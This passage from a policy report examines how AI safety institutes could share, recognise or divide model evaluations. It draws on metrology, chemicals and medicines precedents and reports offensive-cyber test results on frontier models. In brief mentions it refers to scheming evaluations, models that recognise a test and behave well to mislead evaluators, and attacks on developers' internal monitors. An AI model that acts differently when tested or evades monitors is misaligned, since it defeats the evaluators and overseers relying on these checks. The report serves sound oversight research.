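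The two governments may want opposite results on political content. Singer and colleagues report that Chinese evaluators check for outputs that could harm the country's national image. CAISI counts agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions as a fault, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English (CAISI, 2025). A model that repeated the official line could pass a Chinese test and fail an American one, even if both evaluators measured it accurately. Hacking and biology are better subjects for a shared test because both governments have reason to fear the same abilities.

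CAISI has since become less open about political content. In August, Khanna complained in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026) that CAISI no longer published its results on how Chinese models manipulate their outputs. CAISI no longer publishes any research, so UK AISI is the main government source of public results on Chinese models.

### What prevents joint testing

A thorough hacking test can also serve as a guide to hacking, so neither government is likely to give a rival its best tests. Even harmless questions are risky to share. If CAISI gave PortBench to a Chinese institute, it would have to trust that no Chinese developer would train on it.

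Access is also unequal. American and British institutes can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without safeguards. To do the same with a leading American model, a Chinese institute would need the developer's consent and probably the US government's approval, which even the British could not count on in September 2026. China therefore has less to offer in exchange for access to American models, because much of the access to its own models is already open.

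Each side has reasons to doubt the other's results. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, presented CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed American dominance. UK AISI later agreed with CAISI on GLM-5.2, which suggests that CAISI can measure Chinese models fairly, but a Chinese official may not regard a close American ally as independent. Foreigners have even less reason to trust CAICT's anonymous ratings, and Singer and colleagues say the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear.

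American analysts disagree about whether to seek cooperation with China on AI safety. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate on the subject in good faith, and recommends a narrow dialogue backed by the strongest possible pressure through export controls. GMF's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* stresses dangers that both countries face, including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of human control. In joint testing, neither side has to rely on the other's promises if both can rerun the test. McGuire's objection therefore applies more strongly to agreements about unreleased models than to work on public ones.

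Other countries may also feel pressure to choose a side. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, which many analysts see as a rival to an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*. The Business Times reports that the US State Department drafted a letter warning 35 governments that joining China's framework would exclude them from the American one. The department had not sent it by mid-August.

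### Dialogues and shared research agendas

Experts have kept talking despite these obstacles. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about extreme risks. He also sits on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a shared research agenda, with Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the head of the Frontier Model Forum. The agenda's topics include testing before deployment, resistance to attack and the ability to interrupt a running system.

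On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on evaluation and standards. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, and argued that reproducible tests build trust. The participants discussed mutual recognition of standards, but the organisers did not announce a joint test.

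Government talks have been less regular. Direct engagement between the United States and China on AI safety stopped for two years after a meeting in May 2024. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

### The November 2026 proposal

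The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contains the most specific plan for joint testing. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and the contributors included CAICT, Chinese developers and the British Standards Institution. The report does not represent the views of these organisations, and it does not cover military AI.

Under the plan, evaluators would start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and would explore mutual recognition of results gradually. They would agree on how to classify risks, set test conditions and present results. They could then build benchmarks together and jointly attack models under controlled conditions. They would also report a model's dangerous abilities separately from the risk that remains with its safeguards on. For an open-weight model, the two can be almost the same, because users can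 remove the safeguards.

The conference suggests starting with AI agents, high-risk applications, hacking and fraud, critical systems and biosecurity. Its survey of 24 countries found that fewer than 40% had reasonably stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, and fewer than 30% had them for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders. Many countries would therefore need tools and training before they could contribute much.

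This order makes sense, because exchanging methods requires much less trust than accepting a rival's verdict. In a first exercise, each institute could run a public benchmark on a Chinese open-weight model, using its own computers, and then compare records with the others, as the Network's members did with Meta's Llama in 2024. Nobody would have to share secrets or ask a developer for access. The plan does not specify who would convene such an exercise, and neither CnAISDA nor the Network can order its members to join one.

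## How older networks accept each other's tests

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each body accepts the others' test results as its own. Chemicals regulators have had such an agreement since 1981 and national measurement institutes since 1999. Five medicines regulators divide the work of assessing new drugs, but each makes its own final decision. Like today's AI evaluators, these groups all began without a leader.

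### National measurement institutes

A national measurement institute keeps a country's most accurate standards for quantities such as mass and voltage, and calibrates instruments against them. In the 1980s, many American regulators wanted every calibration to be traceable to the American institute, NIST, even when the manufacturer was abroad. *The CIPM MRA* (Henson, 2015) describes how this caused foreign manufacturers expense and delay and gave NIST extra work. The major trading nations each made an agreement with NIST, which eased the problem. Smaller nations had too little trade for an agreement to be a priority.

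The number of agreements between pairs also grows quickly, with ten institutes needing 45 and 38 needing 703. On 14 October 1999 the directors of 38 national institutes, along with two international organisations, instead signed a single arrangement, usually called the CIPM MRA after the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which drew it up. The committee had first noted the problem 16 years earlier.

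The CIPM has overall responsibility, and its permanent office, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), coordinates the work. Specialist committees choose which measurements to compare. A joint committee of the BIPM and regional organisations handles the institutes' claims about what they can measure and decides by consensus.

CIPM's arrangement, *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), requires an institute to take part in comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same thing, and to have a quality-control system for its routine work. The institute then declares what quantities it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. Experts from its own region review these claims first, then experts from other regions. In November 2026, BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* listed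 2,076 comparisons and 26,448 approved claims from 262 participants.

Signatories recognise each other's certificates only for the quantities and ranges on that list. The arrangement has no legal force and does not bind regulators in a signatory's country. If a comparison shows a significant deviation that an institute cannot resolve, the institute must either withdraw the service or declare a larger uncertainty.

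The arrangement has no legal force, but it has saved companies money. Henson gives the example of a Korean manufacturer that was building two offshore platforms for an oil consortium in Russia. About 10,000 instruments on the platforms needed calibrations traceable to Russian standards. The Russian institute allowed the work to be done in Korea because both countries' institutes belonged to the arrangement. According to the Korean institute, this saved $16 million.

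The institutes also save money. BIPM's *Evolving needs for metrology* summarises a study in which the consultancy KPMG estimated that each institute saved about €75,000 for every other institute with which it had mutual recognition, or about €85 million a year in total. KPMG called these savings notional. Separate agreements on that scale would have cost so much that the institutes would probably never have made most of them.

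The main recorded failure is the workload. The institutes expected a lot of work at the start, but new members and new fields kept adding to it, and a few leading institutes did most of it. In CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016), the review group asked that the total effort not rise further. It recommended a typical limit of three institutes per region in global comparisons that pass one object from laboratory to laboratory. The group also wanted less duplicate review of claims and told institutes not to judge their success by the number of claims alone. The chemistry committee kept its full review by other regions because some regions did not yet have enough experts to review claims alone.

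### Chemical safety tests

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a binding system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. The OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* explains the 1981 rule that a member must accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The guidelines standardise the test methods, and the principles govern how a laboratory organises, performs and reports its studies. The OECD says all 38 of its members and seven other countries take part.

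Regulators must accept each other's data but can draw their own conclusions from it. A Japanese regulator cannot reject a Canadian toxicity study because it prefers a different method, but it can still decide that the pesticide is too dangerous to sell.

Good Laboratory Practice began partly as a response to fraud. The United States introduced its rules in 1978 after a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested products for manufacturers, according to LIMSWiki's *Good laboratory practice*. Staff there had fabricated safety data.

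A second binding OECD decision, from 1989, requires each member to have a national programme for monitoring laboratories, according to the Swiss Notification Authority for Chemicals' *GLP Compliance Monitoring Programme* (2023). British inspectors visit a laboratory every 12 to 30 months and audit both finished and continuing studies, according to *Good laboratory practice (GLP) for safety tests on chemicals* (2025). They normally give at least ten working days' notice. The OECD arranges for members to evaluate each national programme on site every ten years. It postponed all the visits due in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, so some programmes went more than ten years without one.

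The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) puts the net saving to governments and industry at more than €309 million a year. About two-thirds of the gross saving comes from 11 new pesticides. Testing each one costs about €21.5 million, and manufacturers sell each in an average of 3.5 world regions. The OECD assumed, based on a survey of companies, that without the system each region after the first would reject 35% of the data and require new tests. The saving per pesticide is 2.5 × 0.35 × €21.5 million, or about €18.8 million.

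Nobody can observe the 35% figure directly, because the system has existed for decades. Halving it would halve the saving on pesticides. The OECD also subtracted only €8.4 million in costs, which covered its own secretariat and governments' participation in the programme. It left out the cost of laboratory inspections, for which a British facility pays between £1,825 and £36,510 a year. The saving is probably still large, but its size depends heavily on assumptions.

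### Medicines regulators

The Access Consortium consists of the medicines regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Its members take turns as chair, and Britain's regulator, the MHRA, took over from Switzerland's for 2026. The members divide the work before it starts, whereas the other two systems mostly deal with accepting finished results.

A company that applies to sell a new drug in at least two of the five countries can ask for a joint review. When the company files its application, the regulators agree on how to divide the work, according to Health Canada's *Access Consortium*. For example, Canada might evaluate the data on the drug's quality and manufacture while Australia evaluates another part. The regulators also meet companies together to hear about drugs in development, which helps them plan for future applications, according to the British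 government's *Access Consortium*.

Each regulator still approves or rejects the drug for its own country. The TGA's *Access Consortium New Active Substance (NAS) Work-Sharing Initiative* lists drugs that the Australian regulator has approved this way. The members assess a company's evidence and do not take their own measurements, so they have no laboratory results to compare. Their main safeguard seems to be a small membership of established regulators.

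The Access Consortium's benefits are harder to measure than those of the chemicals system. *Access Consortium*, from Singapore's regulator HSA, lists reducing duplication as one of the group's aims, but an aim is much weaker evidence of a benefit than a measured saving.

### Scoring a comparison between laboratories

When two laboratories measure the same thing and get different results, they need a way to tell whether the difference matters. Calibration laboratories often use the E score, which Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* describes:

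E = (*x* − *x*_ref) / √(*U*² + *U*_ref²)

Here *x* is the laboratory's result and *x*_ref is the reference value. *U* and *U*_ref are their expanded uncertainties, which are margins of error at a confidence level of about 95%. A score between −1 and 1 counts as agreement, and a score outside that range counts as disagreement. The organisers can fix the reference value before the comparison or calculate it from the participants' results.

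Suppose an AI institute finds that a model solves 62% of a set of tasks, with an uncertainty of 6 percentage points, and the reference value is 50%, with an uncertainty of 5 points. Then E = 12/√(6² + 5²), or about 1.5, so the results disagree. If both uncertainties were correct, chance would produce a gap this large well under 1% of the time.

The institute may have been better at drawing out the model's abilities, with better prompts or more attempts per task. It may have tested a newer version of the model, or one without safeguards. Its scoring software may have accepted wrong answers, or the model may have found the answers online. The reference could also be too low, perhaps because a limit on output length cut the model off.

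Another possibility is that both uncertainties are too small. A margin of 6 points is about what an institute would get from 250 tasks with one attempt at each, if it counted only the luck involved in which tasks it used. That leaves nothing for the choice of prompts, although scores in the Network's 2024 pilot differed by more than nine points between teams that had prompted the same model differently. If the uncertainty from elicitation were 8 points, the result would change as follows:

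| Uncertainties included | Institute | Reference | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks only | 62% ± 6 | 50% ± 5 | 1.5 |
| Elicitation added for the institute | 62% ± 10 | 50% ± 5 | 1.1 |
| Elicitation added for both | 62% ± 10 | 50% ± 9.4 | 0.9 |

The results in the last row agree only because neither is precise. An institute could always pass by declaring a large enough uncertainty, and in this example ± 11 would be enough. Measurement institutes have a reason not to do this, because they publish their uncertainties and a customer who needs precision can go elsewhere. An AI institute would need similar pressure, such as a government that refused to rely on imprecise results.

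### Could AI institutes recognise each other's tests?

Before the Network's first meeting in 2024, *Safer together*, a paper by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, proposed mutual recognition among the AI institutes. A model tested by one institute would gain credibility with all of them, which would avoid repeated work and reduce costs for developers. *Safer together* also warned against relying too heavily on partners for critical safety work, because a diplomatic dispute could end the cooperation.

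The OECD's figures are a poor guide to what AI institutes would save. Chemical companies save money because regulators would otherwise make them repeat expensive tests, but few laws require a developer to repeat an AI evaluation in another country. The institutes would mainly save their own staff time, and part of that would go into running the system. Measurement institutes still repeat some of each other's measurements so that they can accept the rest, and AI institutes would have to do the same.

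#### Models that change within months

A chemical is the same substance wherever and whenever a laboratory tests it, so a study can remain useful for decades. Recognition of an AI test result would apply only to the version tested and would lose much of its value when the developer released the next one.

The measurement institutes' approach copes better with this because they recognise what a laboratory can do, not only individual results. An AI institute might earn recognition for automated tests of biological knowledge and keep it as new models appeared. AI institutes could demonstrate this skill by all testing the same open-weight model, since a saved copy of its parameters does not change. That copy would serve the same purpose as the objects that measurement institutes send between laboratories.

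But skill at testing an old model may not carry over to a new one. An institute that is good at testing chatbots may be bad at testing agents, so comparisons would have to be frequent. The measurement institutes took more than four years after signing to finish their first round, and longer in chemistry. AI institutes would need to compare results on one or two kinds of test within weeks, which leaves no time for anything like two rounds of international review for thousands of claims.

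#### Skill in elicitation

The chemicals system works partly because the Test Guidelines leave laboratories less discretion. AI institutes could also agree on fixed prompts, tools and numbers of attempts, but they might then underestimate a new model. An inspection modelled on Good Laboratory Practice could confirm that an institute had tested the right version and kept complete records, but it would be much less effective at showing whether the institute had tried hard enough to find what the model can do.

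If an institute reports that a model broke into a simulated network and shares the full record, another institute can check the claim without repeating the test. A report that the model failed is harder to accept, because a more skilled team might have got it to succeed. AI institutes could therefore start by recognising each other's findings of dangerous abilities, and be slower to accept findings that a model is safe. Developers would gain less from this than from full recognition, since they mostly want institutes to accept the reassuring results.

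#### No agreed reference value

A measurement institute whose result is far from the reference value usually has a problem to fix, but in AI evaluation the unusual result may be the correct one. Suppose four institutes find that a model solves about 50% of a set of tasks, and a fifth reaches 62% through better elicitation. A reference value based on the majority would make the fifth result look wrong, although it is the best evidence of what the model can do. Unusual results can also come from mistakes. In the Network's pilot, a fault in one team's software lowered its score. The E score can't distinguish between these cases, so the institutes would have to read each other's test records.

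The CIPM allows for cases in which a reference value makes no technical sense. The measurement institutes then publish the difference between each pair of results, with its uncertainty. AI institutes could start the same way, without first agreeing on the correct score.

#### Secret results

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) publishes each measurement institute's result in a comparison, so anyone can see which institutes disagreed. AI institutes could do this for a public mathematics test, but not for a test that uses secret information about weapons. Doing well in the mathematics comparison would also be weak evidence that an institute can run the weapons test well.

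Two governments that already share secrets could compare their sensitive tests privately and recognise each other's results. The CIPM's arrangement allows its signatories to make separate agreements of this kind. But if the most important AI tests all depended on such agreements, the institutes would return to agreements between pairs, which smaller countries would again have the most trouble getting. The other members would have to take each pair's conclusions on trust.

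#### Sharing the work instead

The medicines regulators' approach avoids some of these difficulties. If a developer gave the same version of a model to several institutes, one could test hacking while another tested biology, and each government could draw its own conclusions from all the reports. The institutes would not need a reference value, but they would still have to trust each other's elicitation. They could also meet developers together to learn which models were coming.

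Medicines regulators have two advantages over AI institutes. A company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug, so it has a strong reason to file a complete application and wait. Most AI institutes have no such power. Drug companies also supply most of the evidence, whereas an AI institute needs its own test ready when the model arrives.

#### When a partner withdraws

An institute that accepts a partner's tests may stop developing its own and come to depend on that partner, a risk The Future Society has warned about. A measurement institute must give six months' notice before it leaves the CIPM's arrangement, which gives the others some time to adjust. The White House gave no such notice in September 2026 when it asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. Six months would also be a reasonable minimum for AI institutes, since UK AISI needed five months to build its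 Zero Energy test even with the staff already in place.

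## What is tested twice and what is not tested

Institutes need to know what the others already test to divide their work sensibly or rely on each other's results. Researchers have partly worked this out from what developers and evaluators publish. A few subjects get a great deal of attention, and some get almost none.

### Maps of who tests what

The most detailed study covers harms to society rather than weapons or cyberattacks. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven subjects, giving 0 for no reported evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test and its context.

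Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this difference comes from the way the scoring works. A developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out, while an outside study counted only for the subjects it covered. The averages are therefore weak evidence that developers test badly, but good evidence that they often report nothing. The counts are more informative:

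| Subject | Developers' release reports with no evaluation | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

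A study of ten models adds ten results to the last column. Just over half of all outside results concern sensitive content. Interviewees from the developers said that companies worry about their reputations and that sensitive content is easier to measure than the other subjects.

Outsiders report much of the information on bias that developers leave out. They can't do the same for working conditions, because only the developer knows whom it hired to label data and on what terms. Energy use is nearly as hard to study from outside. Developers' reporting on it fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, so they aren't leaving it out only because they are unable to report it. One of the ten people Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that evaluations often ran only if they helped the product, affected business metrics or met a legal requirement. The sample is small, but the decline in reporting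 fits that account.

They left out reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, which mostly concern other risks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* comes closer to mapping dangerous-capability testing. It traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards like the one for GPT-6 Astra. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations, which leaves about 166 for everyone else. The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some of those developers help fund them. System cards are an incomplete record, though, since a test that an institute reported only to its own ministers would not appear in one.

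The pattern is different for public benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer. These announcements are partly advertising, and the study excluded model cards, where developers put more of their safety results.

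*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 public results from many sources, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

These figures make duplication look like a small problem, at least in public. Second results are rare, and about half of them disagree with the first, so they add information. But 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting that another team would need to repeat the test, so a reader who finds two different scores usually cannot tell whether someone made a mistake or the two teams ran the model differently. Studies of published results also cannot detect tests that customers and governments repeat privately.

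### Coverage by risk, model, language and stage

Developers' safety frameworks influence which of the most dangerous abilities get tested. Most of these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Only a minority cover subjects such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. Coverage also varies by developer. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed tests for scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) at some companies and none at others.

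Another gap is developers' internal use of their own models. Employees and AI agents may work with a model inside the company long before the public can. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. Partial exceptions include AISI's attacks on the monitors that leading companies use internally, from which it published early lessons in July 2026.

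Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that few covered output other than text, and that most tested the model without the setting in which people use it. Their review is old for this field, but Singapore was still trying to close the second gap in its 2026 paper on testing whole systems.

The known pattern looks roughly like this:

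| | Main testers | Repeated by a second body? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | | | |
| Hacking | Developers, UK AISI, CAISI, Irregular | Often | Networks with live defenders |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Developers, SecureBio, institutes | Sometimes, partly in secret | Public comparison of results |
| Deception and loss of control | Developers, UK AISI, Apollo Research, METR | Sometimes | Models that recognise a test |
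| Manipulation | Developers, UK AISI | Apparently seldom | Outside tests of new models |
| Bias and unequal performance | Academics and other outsiders | Often for popular models | Developers' own reports |
| Energy use and working conditions | Developers, with some outside work on energy | Seldom | Data that only developers hold |
| **Type of model** | | | |
| Leading American closed models | Developers and the outsiders they choose | Often | Models withheld from an evaluator |
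| Chinese open-weight models | CAISI, UK AISI, Chinese evaluators | Yes, for hacking | Outside tests before release |
| Less prominent models | Their developers, a few academics | Seldom | Most risks |
| Image, audio and video models | Developers, some outsiders | Less than for text | Most risks |
| **Language** | | | |
| English | Nearly every evaluator | Often | Fewest gaps |
| Ten other languages in the 2025 joint exercises | Members of the Network | In part | Newer models |
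| Most other languages | A few specialists | Seldom | Most risks |
| **Stage** | | | |
| Before release | Developers and the outsiders they choose | Sometimes | Time and access |
| After release | Anyone with ordinary access | Most often | Versions without safeguards |
| Inside the developer | Developers, with some work by UK AISI | Seldom | Live internal systems |

Combining these categories reveals more gaps. Hacking is the best-covered risk and Chinese open-weight models get regular attention, yet outsiders rarely test a Chinese model's hacking ability before its release. Six risks, four types of model, three groups of languages and three stages make 216 combinations. The field has so few specialists that a lead body could not cover them all in depth. It would have to choose which to leave out, as evaluators now do separately.

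### Why evaluators leave gaps

Some gaps would arise even if every evaluator chose sensibly. If ten evaluators each pick one of ten equally important areas at random, the chance that all ten miss a particular area is 0.9^10, or about 35%. On average, about 3.5 areas go untested and about 2.6 get two or more tests.

Adding evaluators would reduce the number of untested areas only slowly. If each evaluator chose an area at random, it would take 22 of them to bring the average number of untested areas below one. A lead could cover all ten areas with the original ten evaluators by assigning one to each. The ten evaluators could also cover every area without a lead if they chose in turn, announced their choices and were willing to take what remained.

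Real evaluators cluster more than this. If three popular areas split 80% of the choices equally and the other seven split the rest, about 5.4 areas would go untested on average. These numbers are illustrative, but there are good reasons to expect clustering.

Funding is one reason evaluators test the same things. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources fund evaluators more often than chance would explain. Evaluators that apply to the same funders have a reason to study what those funders care about. Expertise has a similar effect, since a team of security researchers cannot easily switch to virology.

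Existing tests also attract more testing. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe benchmarks as coordination devices, because a popular one defines what counts as progress. They think this influence plausibly extends to what funders support, what companies try to break and which failures regulators notice, though they argue for this rather than measure it. The work involved also favours risks that already have tests. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) uses 19 public benchmarks to cover the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, whereas an evaluator interested in a risk that nobody has measured would have to build a test first.

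Few developers promise to look for previously unknown risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, and most scored close to zero on commitments to identify such risks. A company may do more than its framework promises, but outsiders cannot count on it.

A lead could close some of these gaps by assigning the work. An evaluator that already employs Kiswahili speakers may only need someone to ask and pay for it. For energy use, the lead would also need the power to obtain developers' data. Privacy is harder still. Reuel and colleagues attribute the sparse reporting on it partly to a lack of reliable methods, so the chosen evaluator would have to do research before it could test.

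### When a second test helps

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability, so even a thorough test may be worth repeating.

Suppose each of two tests misses a real danger 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But suppose a shared blind spot makes both tests miss it 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, each test misses it with probability *r*, where 0.2 + 0.8*r* = 0.3, so *r* is 0.125. If the errors in those cases are independent, the overall chance that both tests miss the danger is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125², or about 21%.

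| Chance of missing the danger | One test | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| Shared blind spot | 30% | 21.3% | 20.2% |

With the shared blind spot, the third test lowers the risk by only about one percentage point, however carefully the evaluator runs it.

With the same invented figures, if only ten evaluators were available, they could test ten areas once each. If every area contained one danger, they would miss three on average. If they tested five areas twice instead, they would miss 5.45, because nobody would examine the other five. Testing an area twice makes sense when it matters much more than another. Moving an evaluator from a minor area to a second test in a major one raises the chance of a miss by 70 percentage points in the minor area and lowers it by 21 points in the major one. The move reduces expected harm only if a miss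 in the major area would do more than 3.3 times as much harm as one in the minor area. With the shared blind spot, that threshold rises to eight times.

Hacking or biological weapons might easily pass the first threshold when compared with a minor risk. Whether they pass the second depends on how different the two tests are, and evaluators share a lot. Many use UK AISI's Inspect software. The Future of Life Institute's table lists Intercode, one of the two hacking benchmarks in the Network's third joint exercise, among Google's own tests. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps, which helped to build Zero Energy, offers simulated networks to government agencies and others. If several institutes bought their networks from one supplier, their tests might rely on the same assumptions about how attackers behave, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

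Evaluators can also miss the same dangers because they work under similar constraints. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. Evaluators with small token budgets could agree closely and all underestimate the model. Short or shallow access from the developer has a similar effect, and Charnock and colleagues argue that broader access would mean fewer missed dangers. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could mislead every evaluator.

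Evaluators can still produce largely independent evidence. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware and found a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI used a simulated company network and also found a large improvement. These results are stronger evidence than two runs of Intercode would have been, because the tasks were different enough that one faulty puzzle or network could not explain both.

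### Landau and Sagan on redundancy

Scholars of public administration have long argued about whether overlapping agencies are wasteful. Reformers in the 1960s wanted to give each task to one agency, but the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He drew his argument from engineering, and opened with an emergency landing in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to make up for a damaged rudder. If backups fail independently, each added backup multiplies the chance of total failure by its own chance of failing, so engineers can build a reliable system from unreliable parts. Landau thought the same was true of government and saw the American separation of powers as an example.

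This is a strong argument for having more than one body able to test for the worst dangers. When UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, American evaluators still had the model. A single world institute would have been cheaper, but if it had lost access, there would have been no other government tester. Landau's argument also depends on independence, because a second set of brakes is no use if the failure of the first set disables it.

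In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argued against relying on redundancy. He argued that adding more guards at a nuclear site could make it less secure.

Backups may fail for the same reason, and a backup can itself cause an accident. In 1966 a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Each extra evaluator is likewise another place where a dangerous model could get out of control. CyberScoop reports that both UK AISI and Irregular told OpenAI about incidents during their cyber tests in 2026. If each of five testers had an independent 5% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident would be about 23%. Besides taking staff time, extra tests of a dangerous ability therefore add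 a risk of accidents that extra tests of bias mostly do not.

People take less care when they think someone else is also checking. Suppose two evaluators each relax because they know about the other, and each one's chance of missing a danger rises from 30% to 55%. Even if their errors were independent, the pair would do no better than one careful evaluator. Published accounts do not show that any evaluator has become less careful for this reason. The risk is greatest when each has only a vague idea of the other's work. For example, someone who heard that UK AISI had examined how easily monitors could catch GPT-6 Astra might not know that the institute never completed the tests on agents.

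Backups can make people overconfident, so that they take risks they would otherwise avoid. A developer with three favourable outside reports might release a model sooner or with looser safeguards, and the added risk could outweigh the reports' benefit. Evaluators can counter this by stating plainly how little a short test proves, as Apollo Research did about its three days with Astra.

Sagan's objections are good reasons not to judge coverage by counting evaluators, but they do not refute Landau's argument, which already required independence. Tests also have an advantage over guards, because teams whose tests disagree can compare their records and find the fault, as the Network's members did in 2024, while guards who disagree about a threat may not have time to find out who is right. This works only if a second test exists and both teams are willing to share their records.

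### A test that only one body could run

Hacking gets more attention than any other dangerous ability, yet some of the most important evidence about it comes from a single test. In April 2026, after testing Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI acknowledged that its simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the institute planned to build hardened, defended networks. These soon became more urgent, as AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both existing networks, solving The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the previously unsolved Cooling Tower in three of ten.

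Zero Energy filled part of that gap. It has separate corporate, management and research zones, and automated protection on individual machines. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed.

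The prediction failed partly because models improve while evaluators are building a test, so a test designed to be just too hard for today's models is likely to be too easy by the time it is ready. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a leading model can complete alone doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would slightly more than double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy.

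GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which leaves little doubt that it can usually solve this network. With so few runs, its true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence. It is less certain how far the result applies elsewhere, and more runs like these would not reduce that uncertainty, because every run used the same small network, with the same router fault and nobody responding to alarms. Mathur says in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of the simulation will have better isolation and two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

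Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But Help Net Security reports that the centre did not regard the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. It told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The centre based its advice on its knowledge of ordinary security practice as well as on Zero Energy. The result came from one institute's test on one network, and no other body had checked it with a comparable test.

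Only UK AISI can run Zero Energy, because it has good reasons to keep the design secret and few other institutes could spare the staff to build their own network. If the interruptions of autumn 2026 had continued into December, no other body could have run the test on the new OpenAI models. The published results cover only OpenAI's models. UK AISI plans to test other companies' models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, but until it does, nobody can compare different companies' models on this task.

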